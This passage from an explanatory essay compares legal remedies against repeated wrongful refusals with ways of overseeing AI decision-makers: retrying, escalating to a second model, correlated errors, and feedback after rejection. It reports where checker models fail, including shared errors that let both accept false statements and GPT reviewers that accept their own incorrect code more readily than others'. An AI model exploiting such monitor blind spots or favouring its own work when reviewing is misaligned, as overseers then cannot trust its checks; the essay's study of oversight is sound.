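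The choice of order mattered greatly to the applicant, because another remittal could have lost him the permanent visa he had applied for. Under rules that had come into force two months earlier, his application would have become one for a temporary visa if a court had quashed the refusal and ordered the minister to reconsider. The government argued that he was really asking for such an order. The High Court replied that it was enforcing its first order and not quashing anything, so he kept his claim to a permanent visa.

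The High Court reached its answer by elimination, without weighing the evidence that he was a refugee. The tribunal had already dealt with that, and the minister had no objections left. This method works if the decision-maker has to give all its reasons at once. A language model can keep producing new reasons, so an overseer who wants to rule them out should make it address every requirement in its first decision, and should then refuse to consider new objections based on the same file.

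The outcome still depended on the minister obeying the court. In *Rule of law concerns regarding systems of judicial review in asylum cases*, Frasca (2019) describes Belgian officials who refused to issue humanitarian visas to Syrians after courts ordered them to. Even when a court orders a particular result, the decision-maker still has to issue the decision, unlike when the court substitutes its own.

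### Courts that annul and courts that decide

Bobek calls review "cassation" if the court can only quash a decision and send it back, and "alteration" if it can also substitute its own. Many countries use both, depending on the subject. Since 2018 Hungarian courts have had a general power to alter official decisions, but asylum remained an exception.

A set of studies in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* examines how this would work for automated decisions. Researchers put hypothetical cases to lawyers from eleven legal systems, and De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares the answers to three of the cases. The answers are predictions about invented facts, so they are better evidence of how lawyers understand their own systems than of what a judge would do in a particular case.

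In *Case 5* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm produces a demand for more tax and a penalty. The taxpayer's income is the same as the year before, and the authority can't explain the demand. The experts mostly expected a court to strike down the demand, but they differed on who would then work out the right amount.

| Legal system | Who decides next |
|---|---|
| Austria | The court, which must establish the facts itself |
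| Germany | The court, which sets the correct tax |
| France | The court, which can cancel or reduce the tax |
| Netherlands | The tax authority, possibly with a deadline and instructions |
| United Kingdom | The tax authority, following the judgment |
| European Union | The authority, following the judgment |

The EU doesn't collect taxes, so its entry concerns a similar penalty imposed by an EU body. Dutch courts have an intermediate option called the administrative loop, in which the authority repairs its decision while the appeal is pending. In the United States, the experts thought a federal court was unlikely to decide the tax afresh, but the taxpayer could appeal to a human official within the tax service.

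In Germany, whether a court decides a case itself or sends it back depends on whether officials have discretion, the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. Tax officials have none over how much tax someone owes, so a judge can work out the figure without taking a choice away from them. In *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), an online platform blocks a restaurant owner's application for a €5,000 pandemic bonus and doesn't tell her which requirement she has failed. The German experts, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, describe three possible results. If she is eligible, the court grants the bonus. If she isn't, it upholds the refusal even though nobody gave proper reasons. If the refusal was unlawful but officials still have discretion, they must decide again without the algorithm, because German law does not allow full automation of discretionary decisions.

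Discretion also seems to explain why the EU expert, Parona, gave different answers in the two cases. He expected the authority to decide the tax penalty again, but thought the Court of Justice might order payment of the bonus, assuming the bonus's conditions were precise and left nothing to judgment.

A licence to run a newspaper kiosk is a harder case because refusing one can involve weighing several considerations. In *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), an authority refuses a licence on the advice of an AI program and gives no further reason. In Austria, the court would still have to decide the application itself. If Germany allowed full automation of such decisions, according to the German experts, a court would usually send the application back to the authority. If the authority had failed to give reasons because its algorithm was too opaque, the court would also bar it from using the algorithm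 in the new decision. The court would grant the licence only if every other outcome would be unlawful.

That ban is a form of escalation, because the case returns to the same authority but a different person or system decides it. Unlike ordinary remittal, it removes the likely source of the error. It also leaves the judge with less work than substitution does. An Austrian tax judge can't simply adopt the algorithm's figure, and has to gather the facts, assess them and write the reasons. An appeals official with five minutes and a one-page summary can't do the same, and substitution helps only if the overseer's answers are accurate enough.

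Asylum fits the German pattern. Under EU law a person who meets the conditions for protection is entitled to it, so officials have no discretion to refuse. The Court of Justice relied on this when it told the Hungarian court to decide. A claim for unemployment support is usually similar, because the woman either meets the conditions or doesn't. An overseer has a weaker case for deciding for itself, for example, which of ten good applicants should get a research grant, because several acceptable choices remain after one is rejected.

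### Would not and could not

Hungary's office had the judgment and could have followed it. A model that counts the same loan as income a second time isn't defying anyone. It may have repeated the refusal because it didn't receive the official's finding, or despite receiving it. Whether *Torubarov* is a good guide to such cases depends on how much the court's reasoning relied on the office's defiance.

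Some of Bobek's reasoning concerns the relation between courts and governments and has little to do with a model that gets a case wrong. He argued that the separation of powers begins to fail when officials disregard final judgments more than occasionally. He did not regard the third refusal as an isolated mistake, because the Hungarian government had defended it as the way the system was supposed to work. His requirement of good faith also assumes a decision-maker that might act in bad faith.

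Bobek's other argument is that a right to go to court does little for an applicant if winning changes nothing, whatever the reason. The Court of Justice relied mainly on this argument. It stressed that Hungarian law gave the Hungarian court no means of making the office comply, which left Torubarov without a final answer or any legal status. None of the Court of Justice's three conditions refers to the office's motives, so they would also have been met if the office had refused him again by mistake.

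This second argument applies to a claimant whose case keeps returning to a model. The legal duty is narrower because it binds courts and comes from EU asylum law and the right to an effective remedy. It gives no new powers to an appeals official in a benefits office or a programmer reviewing code. But an authority probably can't avoid the duty by blaming its software. In *Case 1*, the Estonian expert, Nyman-Metcalf, reports rulings on tree-felling permits in which a court held that an authority remains responsible for a decision even if a computer program proposed it.

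Defiance and inability call for different remedies, however. A fine might persuade a defiant official to comply, but it wouldn't correct a model. But a model's failure may be easier to work around. Another official in the Hungarian office would probably have worked under the same policy, whereas a benefits office whose model misreads loans can give the file to a person who reads them correctly. If such a person is available, the overseer may not need to substitute its own decision. If the model is the only decision-maker, as in the woman's case, the argument for substitution is at least as strong as it was in Hungary.

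An overseer can also infer less from a model's repeated refusal than from an office's. The asylum office's third refusal was a considered position, and a fourth was likely. A model that picks "refuse" 90% of the time may grant the claim on the next attempt by chance. That could justify another try if the overseer has only found a flaw in the reasons and doesn't yet know the right answer. If the overseer has already checked the whole file and found that the woman qualifies, another try can at best produce the answer the overseer already has, while she waits for her money.

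## Why the same model fails the same case again, and how far a different model helps

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer may still recognize a wrong one, and can keep sending the case back until a better answer arrives. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model that decides 64.5% of claims correctly, the formula gives an 87% chance of a correct decision within two attempts, 96% within three and more than 99.99% within ten. On those figures, an overseer who could only reject decisions would lose little except time.

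The formula works for dice because a six is equally likely on every throw. But a model that judges 64.5% of claims correctly has a high chance of being right on some claims and a low chance on others, and most of its errors are on claims where that chance was low. A rejection is therefore evidence that the case is hard for this model, so the retry is less likely to succeed than the first attempt was.

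### Three attempts at a thousand claims

The earlier example had 1,000 benefit claims, 700 easy and 300 hard. On every attempt, the model has a 90% chance of deciding each easy claim correctly and a 5% chance of deciding each hard one correctly. Suppose the overseer accepts every correct decision and returns every wrong one.

On the first attempt the model gets 630 easy claims and 15 hard ones right. The overseer returns the other 355, and only 70 of those are easy.

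| Attempt | Claims to decide | Easy claims among them | Right decisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 700 | 645 | 64.5% |
| Second | 355 | 70 | 77 | 22% |
| Third | 278 | 7 | 20 | 7% |

Three attempts produce 742 right decisions, or 74%, where the formula predicted 96%. Another seven attempts would add only about 78 more.

Hard claims make up a larger share of those still in the loop after each round of attempts. A claim has a 30% chance of being hard before the first attempt, an 80% chance after one rejection, and a chance of more than 97% after two. So an overseer who can't tell hard claims from easy ones by reading them can learn a lot by counting rejections.

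The formula goes wrong in the order of its steps. It averages the model's success rate over all claims and then works out the effect of k attempts. The correct calculation works out the effect of k attempts on each claim and then takes the average:

1 − average of (1 − q)^k

where q is the model's chance on a particular claim. If q is the same for every claim, the two calculations agree. If it varies at all, the correct answer is lower for any number of attempts above one.

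### How far the chance falls

*RetryRoute* contains a proof of how much a failure lowers the chance of success on the next attempt. It assumes that each case has a fixed difficulty and that separate attempts at the same case are independent. Let m be the average of q over the cases still in the loop. After one more failure, the model's chance on the next attempt is

m − Var(q) / (1 − m)

Var(q), the variance of q, measures how widely the model's success rate is spread across those cases, and 1 − m is the model's average failure rate.

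For a case picked at random, the chance that the model fails and then succeeds is the average of (1 − q)q, which equals m(1 − m) − Var(q). Dividing by 1 − m, the chance that the model fails the first time, gives the chance that it succeeds after failing, m − Var(q)/(1 − m). In the example, m is 0.645 and the variance is about 0.152, so the chance of success falls by 0.152 / 0.355, or about 43 percentage points, from 64.5% to 22%.

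A variance can't be negative, so a bare retry, averaged over the cases that come back, is never more likely to succeed than the attempt before it. If all cases were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the chance of success would stay the same. At the other extreme, if the model always succeeded on some cases and never on the rest, the chance would drop to zero after one failure.

An overseer who has the power of escalation can send the case to a second model instead, much as a court can order different members of a tribunal to rehear an appeal. Let r be the second model's chance on a particular case and n its average. After the first model fails, the second model's chance is

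n − Cov(q, r) / (1 − m)

The covariance, Cov(q, r), takes the place of the variance. It is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same cases, and then a failure by the first is evidence that the second is less likely to succeed. If the covariance is zero, the failure is no evidence either way, and if it is negative, the failure is evidence that the second model is more likely to succeed.

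In *RetryRoute*'s worked example, a second model is right on 95% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, or 75.5% overall. It is right on only 43% of the 355 claims that the first model got wrong, but that is still 152 claims, about twice as many as retrying the first model would correct.

Some of this gain comes from the second model being better rather than different. Suppose a second model also gets 64.5% of claims right. If it has a 90% chance of getting each of the same 700 claims right and a 5% chance on each of the same 300, it gets 22% of the returned claims right, which is no better than a retry. If its hard claims are a random 300, unrelated to the first model's, it gets 64.5% of the returned claims right. The overseer can't tell which of these situations applies just from knowing that a different developer made the model.

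The drop in the second model's chance of success also affects when to stop. In the worked example, an attempt by the second model costs four times as much as one by the first. After the first model fails twice, the second model's chance has dropped from 75.5% to 32%, and at the example's prices it is better to give up than to try it. A rule that ignores what the first model's failures imply about the second would try it anyway. Giving up may be acceptable when editing a photograph, but a benefits office still owes the claimant a decision.

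### Thirty thousand edited images

*RetryRoute*'s tests concern AI agents that edit images. The agent sends an editing model an image and an instruction, such as replacing the word "WOOD" on a sign with "LAND". A program called a judge checks the result, and the agent tries again if the judge rejects it. The researchers produced 30,042 edited images with six openly available models, using requests from three public collections. Two AI judges scored every image. The researchers ran the cheapest model in each group eight times on each request and the others twice. Repeated runs differed only in their random seed, and the model received no feedback between them.

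Retries did worse than first tries in all 50 combinations of model, test set and judge. On requests in English, FLUX.2 [klein], a small and fast model, passed 14% of the edits it had just failed when it tried them again. A version of Qwen-Image-Edit, which takes about seven times as long, passed 44% of those same edits, about three times as many. That was still below the 73% it passed on its first try across all requests, so requests that were hard for one model were often hard for the other.

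Eight attempts by FLUX brought its total to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed practically everything.

A retry can still be worthwhile when it takes little computing time. Including the judge's time, a second attempt by FLUX took 110 seconds of processor time per successful edit, compared with 114 for an attempt by Qwen-Image-Edit. A third attempt by FLUX took about twice as long per success. The researchers built a program that uses the record of failures to choose between retrying, escalating and giving up. With the same average budget, it completed 89% of the English requests, against 82% for the best policy of retrying a single model. Across all eight groups of tests, it beat such policies by 3.5 to 13.3 percentage points.

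These figures count an edit as successful if the judge accepted it, and the judge was less reliable on later attempts. It combined the scores of two judging programs. When the researchers applied one of them, EditReward, alone, it confirmed 84% to 93% of first-try passes across the groups, but only 51% to 75% of passes that followed a failure. EditReward supplied half of the combined score, so this check was not fully independent. That probably raised the confirmation rates, but it doesn't explain the large drop for late passes.

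The likely reason is that a smaller share of the answers is right in later rounds, while the judge keeps making mistakes at a similar rate. Suppose the overseer of the 1,000 claims accepts every right decision but lets through 5% of the wrong ones. In the first round, 18 of the 663 decisions it accepts are wrong. In the second, 13 of 87 are wrong, so the share of false acceptances rises from under 3% to 15%, even though the overseer's error rate hasn't changed. The researchers recommend being stricter about passes that come after a failure.

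### Programming tasks that no model finished

Image editing is very different from deciding benefit claims, but the pattern is similar in programming, where an attempt can take hours. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, completed 67% of the chains of programming requests on an average attempt. Over eight attempts, it completed 84% of the chains at least once. If each attempt had had an independent 67% chance of success, that figure would have been above 99.9%.

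A model's average success rate is a poor guide to how much retrying will help. Two other models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, completed 50% and 51% of the chains on a single attempt. With eight attempts, GPT-6.1-sol reached 61% and GLM-5.3-Flash reached 78%. Retries helped GPT-6.1-sol less because it tended to succeed or fail on the same chains each time, more than GLM-5.3-Flash did. An overseer who compared only first attempts would miss this difference.

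The models also tended to fail on the same chains. All ten failed their first attempt on 44 chains, whereas the expected number would have been 0.2 if each had failed independently at its own rate. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Stronger models mostly completed the same requests as weaker ones, plus some others, which suggests that escalation in programming works mainly by finding a better model.

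On each of the 19 chains that no model ever completed, all 80 attempts failed.

Faulty tests may have caused some of these failures. An AI judge sorted the 4,787 requests that the models failed on their first attempts, and a second AI judge then ran the code to examine 1,733 doubtful ones more closely. The second judge blamed the tests in 795 cases, usually because a test required something that the request hadn't mentioned. However, another model or another attempt had passed almost all of the 4,787 requests when it started from correct code. When an overseer repeatedly rejects several models' work on the same case, it should check its own standard as well as the work. If the standard is wrong, more attempts will mostly produce more mistaken rejections.

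In the eight attempts, the models started fresh each time and did not know they had failed before. In a smaller experiment, the researchers acted more like an overseer who can only reject. After a failed request, they told the model that verification had failed, without saying why, and let it try to repair its work up to eight times. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, had fixed 30% of their failures after one rejection and 54% to 59% after eight. No round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. If each rejection had fixed 30% of the remaining failures, the total would have been 94%. Telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rejections without a reason.

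### How different is a different model?

Before escalating a case, an overseer would like to know the covariance between the two models' errors on cases of that kind. Several studies have measured something close to this, but "correlated errors" means something different in almost every one, so their percentages and coefficients aren't directly comparable.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 estimation questions to 15 fairly small models and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured each error as the number of powers of ten by which the answer was above or below the truth. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. For two answers from different models, the correlation was lower but still substantial, at 0.59.

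A standard formula turns a correlation ρ into the number of independent answers that would be as informative as N correlated ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from one model, with a correlation of 0.91, are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, while thirty from different models, with a correlation of 0.59, are equivalent to about 1.7. In practice, averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than that of teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

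The same data support an assumption behind the mathematics of retries, that one answer to a question doesn't affect the next. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated from one answer to the next. The answers went wrong together because the model had a persistent error on that question, just as the model in the benefits example has a persistently low chance of getting a hard claim right.

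*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured whether answers were right or wrong rather than how far off they were. The correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one strong model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Though the scale is different, these results also show that asking a second model is a real improvement on retrying the first but still falls well short of getting an independent opinion.

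*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one set of results, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

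This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so an overseer can't use it to predict how often escalation will succeed. It is more useful for judging how much weight to give a second opinion. If a second model also refuses the woman's claim because of the loan, the overseer may take that as confirmation, even though both models may share a mistaken idea of what counts as income.

These measures can give very different results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which suggests very little diversity. But there were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, so more than 98% of the questions got a right answer from at least one model.

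Whether that helps depends on the overseer. Taking the majority answer of the 15 models gave 84% accuracy, less than the 91% that the best model got alone, because the others often made the same mistake and outvoted it. But an overseer who could recognize the right answer could keep rejecting answers until one of the models gave it, and would succeed on every question except those five. For such an overseer, being able to send a case to another model is almost as good as being able to replace the decision, at least on multiple-choice questions.

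Manrique and colleagues attribute one of the five questions that every model failed to a missing document. The question was about a particular government resolution, and the models didn't have its text. Another question depended on a contested legal doctrine, and a third was ambiguous. A sixteenth model would probably have done no better without the resolution's text. South Africa's grant applicants had the same problem when the appeal process barred new evidence. If nothing in the file shows that a deposit was a loan, a different model will lack that information too.

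### When every model is wrong

Choosing among the available models' answers can't help with cases that all the models fail. Chen measured the share of such cases using 67 models for mathematics, 18 for programming and 52 for multiple-choice science.

| Task | Questions | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
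| Graduate science, free answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |

The counts are small, so the percentages are rough. For programming, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 3% to almost 18%.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine this share. Suppose three models each get two of four claims wrong. Model A is wrong on claims 1 and 2, and model B on claims 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on claims 1 and 4, all three models get claim 1 wrong, so escalation can solve only three of the four claims. If model C is wrong on claims 2 and 3 instead, at least one model gets each claim right, so escalation can solve all four. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases because every pair of models has exactly one error in common.

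Chen found that a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of the mathematics questions, less than half the true figure. The gap grew as the pool got larger. Counting joint failures directly is therefore safer. A benefits office could do this by running every model it might use on a few hundred old claims for which it knows the right decision.

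The difference between the two science results comes mainly from question format. When Chen removed the options from 79 multiple-choice questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from zero to ten. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck.

Deciding a claim that the office can only grant or refuse resembles answering a multiple-choice question. If enough models decide the claim, one will probably grant it, whether or not the claimant is entitled to the money. A correct answer reached by luck helps only if the overseer can tell that it is correct. Working out how much to pay someone, from what date and for how long is more like answering an open-ended question, so the overseer should expect more cases that no model gets right.

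### Using the second model as the checker

A second model could check the first model's decisions instead of deciding the returned cases. It would then need to be right where the first is wrong, because it would miss any error they share.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true and false statements separately. They measured how often both models accepted the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

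p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

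Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. The rate varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer choosing a second model should therefore check its error rate on the cases in question before considering who made it.

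The checkers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* had a harder task, judging finished programming work. Each of the ten models reviewed correct and incorrect code by all ten, including its own, and on average they were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted most of the incorrect code. The other three, all GPT models, accepted 68% to 82% of their own incorrect code but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. Reviewing another model's code therefore made these three stricter, but not much better at telling correct code from incorrect.

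## What a rejection does to the model's next attempt

In most of the retries counted so far, the model started afresh, with nothing in its context to show that an earlier attempt had failed. An overseer can also return a case with a note that it rejected the last decision, with or without reasons. The added text can make the next attempt better or worse.

### How little "wrong" says

Suppose the model has to decide how much to pay the woman each month. It gives a 60% probability to one wrong amount, 5% to the right amount and 35% to various other wrong amounts. It picks the first, and the official rejects it without explanation. Crossing out that amount leaves 40% to share among the rest, so the right amount's probability rises to 5/40, or 12.5%. In general, if the rejected output had probability r and the right one p, crossing out the rejected output raises the right one's probability to

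p / (1 − r)

If the model had only two possible outputs, rejecting the wrong one would raise the chance of a correct next attempt to 100%. Here the rejection helps very little, because 52.5 of the 60 percentage points taken from the rejected amount go to other wrong amounts.

A language model doesn't do this calculation. It may work out what was probably wrong and do better than 12.5%, or it may write the same amount again.

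*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* directly compared several kinds of return. GPT-5.4 mini and the larger GPT-5.4 retried real Python bugs that they had failed to fix. For each failure, the model made four new attempts, which differed only in what the software added to the original task.

| Added to the task | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% fixed | 48% fixed |
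| A notice that the last attempt had failed | 31% | 41% |
| The notice and a record of that attempt, with its test results | 43% | 58% |
| The notice and a lesson the model had written from that record | 37% | 47% |

The notice alone made no clear difference to either model. Both models did better with the record than with the notice, but only the smaller model's 12-point gain was statistically significant. The failures came from 46 bugs for one model and 32 for the other, so the remaining differences could easily be chance.

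The record may have helped mainly by making the agent less likely to give up. In the main experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, 31% of plain retries ended without changing the program's code, compared with 14% of retries that had the record. But some of the extra fixes were poor. Among retries that passed the tests for the bug itself, 11 of 71 with the record failed other tests that the correct fix passes, compared with 3 of 54 plain retries.

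### Why small models repeat themselves

When an agent's action fails, the software around it usually adds the action and the error message to the context and prompts the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* measured whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the action. It tested six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office where they had to call software tools to do things like find a contact or write a file. The experiment gave every model the same faulty calls, such as one missing a required detail.

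The paper defines the corrective gain of a failure record as

G = log P(failed action | context before the failure) − log P(failed action | context after it)

G is positive when the record works as intended and makes the failed action less likely. It was negative for all six models, averaging about −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of writing each token of the failed call by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

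To test whether small models repeat failed calls because they don't understand error messages, the experiment replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the software had recorded the call. Most of the effect remained, and the paper attributes 83% of it to the mere presence of the failed call in the context. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they have read, and here that tendency had much more influence than the message that the call had failed. A longer error message that named the correct detail made no measurable difference, and quoting the failed call a second time inside the message made a repeat more likely.

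The paper then compared several ways of handling failed calls, using one model with half a billion parameters that worked through 24 tasks by itself.

| What the software did after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Deleted the failed call and its error | 80% | 33% |
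| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed call removed the text that the model was copying, but the software always chose the most likely token, so the model usually produced the same call again from the restored context. After a failure, the context has to change in some way other than adding the failed text.

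Blocking the failed text clearly reduced repetition. The short description probably did too, though with 24 tasks its effect could still be chance. Neither increased the number of tasks completed. Blocking rules out only one output, so a model that doesn't know the right call writes a different wrong one. The instruction not to repeat failed calls led to more completed tasks but didn't reliably reduce repetition, and the paper doesn't establish why.

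### Fresh attempts against repairs

Many studies of repair compare a model that gets feedback and another attempt with a model that gets neither. The feedback then gets the credit for whatever the extra attempt achieved. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two. Three versions of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 378 short programming tasks and had up to eight retries at each task they failed. The retries came in four forms:

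- a fresh attempt, with nothing added to the task;
- a placebo, which showed the model its failed program and said only that it was incorrect;
- feedback, which showed the failed program and the test results;
- reflection, which gave the same feedback and asked the model to diagnose the failure before rewriting the program.

| Tasks solved within eight retries | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
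|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed programs. For the largest model, results from the four forms were too close to separate. Test results gave no measurable improvement over the placebo at any size. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks without any retries. Feedback raised that by 12 points and fresh attempts raised it by 18, so a study without fresh attempts would have credited the 12-point gain to feedback.

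Verma calls the cause anchoring. When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the attempt before, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding solutions to other tasks had no detectable effect, so longer prompts were not the cause. The penalty for seeing a failed program was larger for models with worse first attempts, whose edits usually start from a bad program. It reached 14 points for a different developer's model that solved only 20% of tasks on its first try.

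Verma found that starting afresh worked best, but in *Feedback That Backfires*, deleting the failed attempt produced the most repetition. The difference comes from random sampling. Verma's retries used a temperature of 0.8, so a fresh attempt could come out differently. In Verma's earlier retries, which always took the most likely token, the model returned exactly the same program every time. An overseer who wants a different attempt therefore has to check that the temperature is above zero or change something in the context.

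### Contamination or hard cases?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns the harm from old failures into a formula. A task has T steps, and the agent must get all of them right. On the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀. After any failed attempt, the errors left in the context raise this to ε₁. The first attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T, so the chance of success within K attempts is

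p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applies this to a coding agent made by the company Verdent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 76.1% on its first try and 81.2% within three. If each try had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three tries would have solved 98.6%. Yang's formula gives 81.2% if p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds, is 11.3%. For an eight-step task, the error rate per step then rises about sevenfold after a failure, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

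Yang reports that the formula fits to within 0.001, but a close fit was practically guaranteed because p₁ could take any value and only one figure was left to match.

Differences in problem difficulty fit the same two figures equally well. Suppose the agent always solves 73.05% of the problems and has an 11.3% chance of solving each of the others at every attempt, with no harm from earlier failures. It would then solve 76.1% on the first try and 81.2% within three. Clearing the context before each retry would raise the share solved within three attempts to 98.6% if contamination is the cause, but would make no difference if difficulty is.

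Yang's own data give reason to suspect that differences in problem difficulty caused Verdent's shortfall. Two other agents started afresh on every try, so their earlier failures could not have affected later tries. One solved 33.2% of problems on its first try and 49.5% within five, where independent tries would have given 86.7%. The other went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with 79.0% for independent tries. Yang attributes these shortfalls to differences in difficulty and treats them as a separate phenomenon that the formula doesn't cover. But Verdent's shortfall was smaller than either, and nothing in its two scores shows that it had a different cause.

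Telling the explanations apart requires an experiment like Verma's, which returns the same cases with and without the failed attempts. The two smaller Qwen models did worse when their failed programs were included, but the drop was 6 or 7 points, far less than the 17 points that Yang attributes to contamination.

### Do stronger models have the same problem?

In *Feedback That Backfires*, larger models copied their failed calls less. A line fitted to the six results suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but the paper gives this figure mainly to warn against using it. The estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when any one model is left out. We can therefore infer little from the small models' results about how the models that companies deploy respond to a rejection.

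Even a large model can fail to benefit from feedback. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write textbook algorithms and prove that the code was correct. A program checked each proof and returned its error messages, and the models could revise their work for up to 15 rounds. In Dafny, one of the three languages tested, the share of tasks that Google's Gemini-3 Flash had solved nearly tripled over those rounds. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds. For the same total amount of generated text, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well by making fresh attempts as by revising, and long chains of revisions often did worse. The researchers didn't make that comparison for Gemini, so some of its gain may have come from having more attempts.

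*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repairing code using error messages with making fresh attempts, for four models on short programming tasks. Five attempts with error messages matched or beat five fresh attempts for the three stronger models, but not for the weakest, which had 8 billion parameters. Repairing also took 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

*RetryRoute* proves that retrying without feedback doesn't improve the success rate on average. So if second attempts succeed more often than first ones, the feedback has probably helped, and we can infer this without a control group.

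*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested whether models could fix security faults in the files that configure cloud services. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 17 of 50 files (34%) on its first attempt. After a security scanner reported what was still wrong, the second attempt fixed 28 of the remaining 33 (85%). The third attempt fixed only one more. The prompt format held the model back on the first attempt, but even with a plainer prompt it fixed only 46%. The scanner's reports were also unusually helpful, because the same scanner determined whether a file passed.

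Feedback also did some harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed three files when given a single plain prompt but failed to fix them in the loop, where the scanner's reports seem to have led it to overcorrect.

Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, found a similar rise and then decline in the success rate over successive tries. An open model, small enough to run on one workstation, attempted 225 programming exercises and received the test output after each failure. In one run it solved 38% of the exercises on the first try, then 60%, 38% and 20% of those remaining on the next three. Hudes then switched the model to a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and it solved 46% of the remaining exercises on the fifth try. The model solved 205 exercises with ten tries without this reasoning, and between 215 and 222 with four tries without it and four with it.

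Hudes also compared two ways of making the switch. Some runs kept the conversation, including all the failed attempts and test output, while others started a new one with a short note that the model's earlier quick attempts had failed. After four quick tries, the runs with a new conversation solved 222 and 219 exercises, and those that kept the old one solved 216, 215 and 217. After two quick tries the results overlapped, with 222 and 219 solved in a new conversation and 220 and 216 in the old one. Runs with identical settings differed by up to four exercises, so a new conversation may help slightly, but the evidence is weak. Although the model ran at temperature zero, a new conversation did not just reproduce the first attempt, because the note and the reasoning mode changed the context.

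Clearing the context doesn't always help stronger agents. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), restarting agents with a fresh context changed how they failed but not how often they succeeded, though each condition had only 20 attempts.

Of these studies, *CodeHOI* (2026) tests models closest to the current best. Its agents write code that simulates hands handling objects. On 40 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had failed, it compared revision with feedback against fresh attempts. Revision solved nine tasks in two rounds. Fresh attempts also solved nine, but took three rounds and cost 1.7 times as much. Feedback also made the checker's acceptances more reliable, with nine of 12 accepted results correct, compared with three of seven without it.

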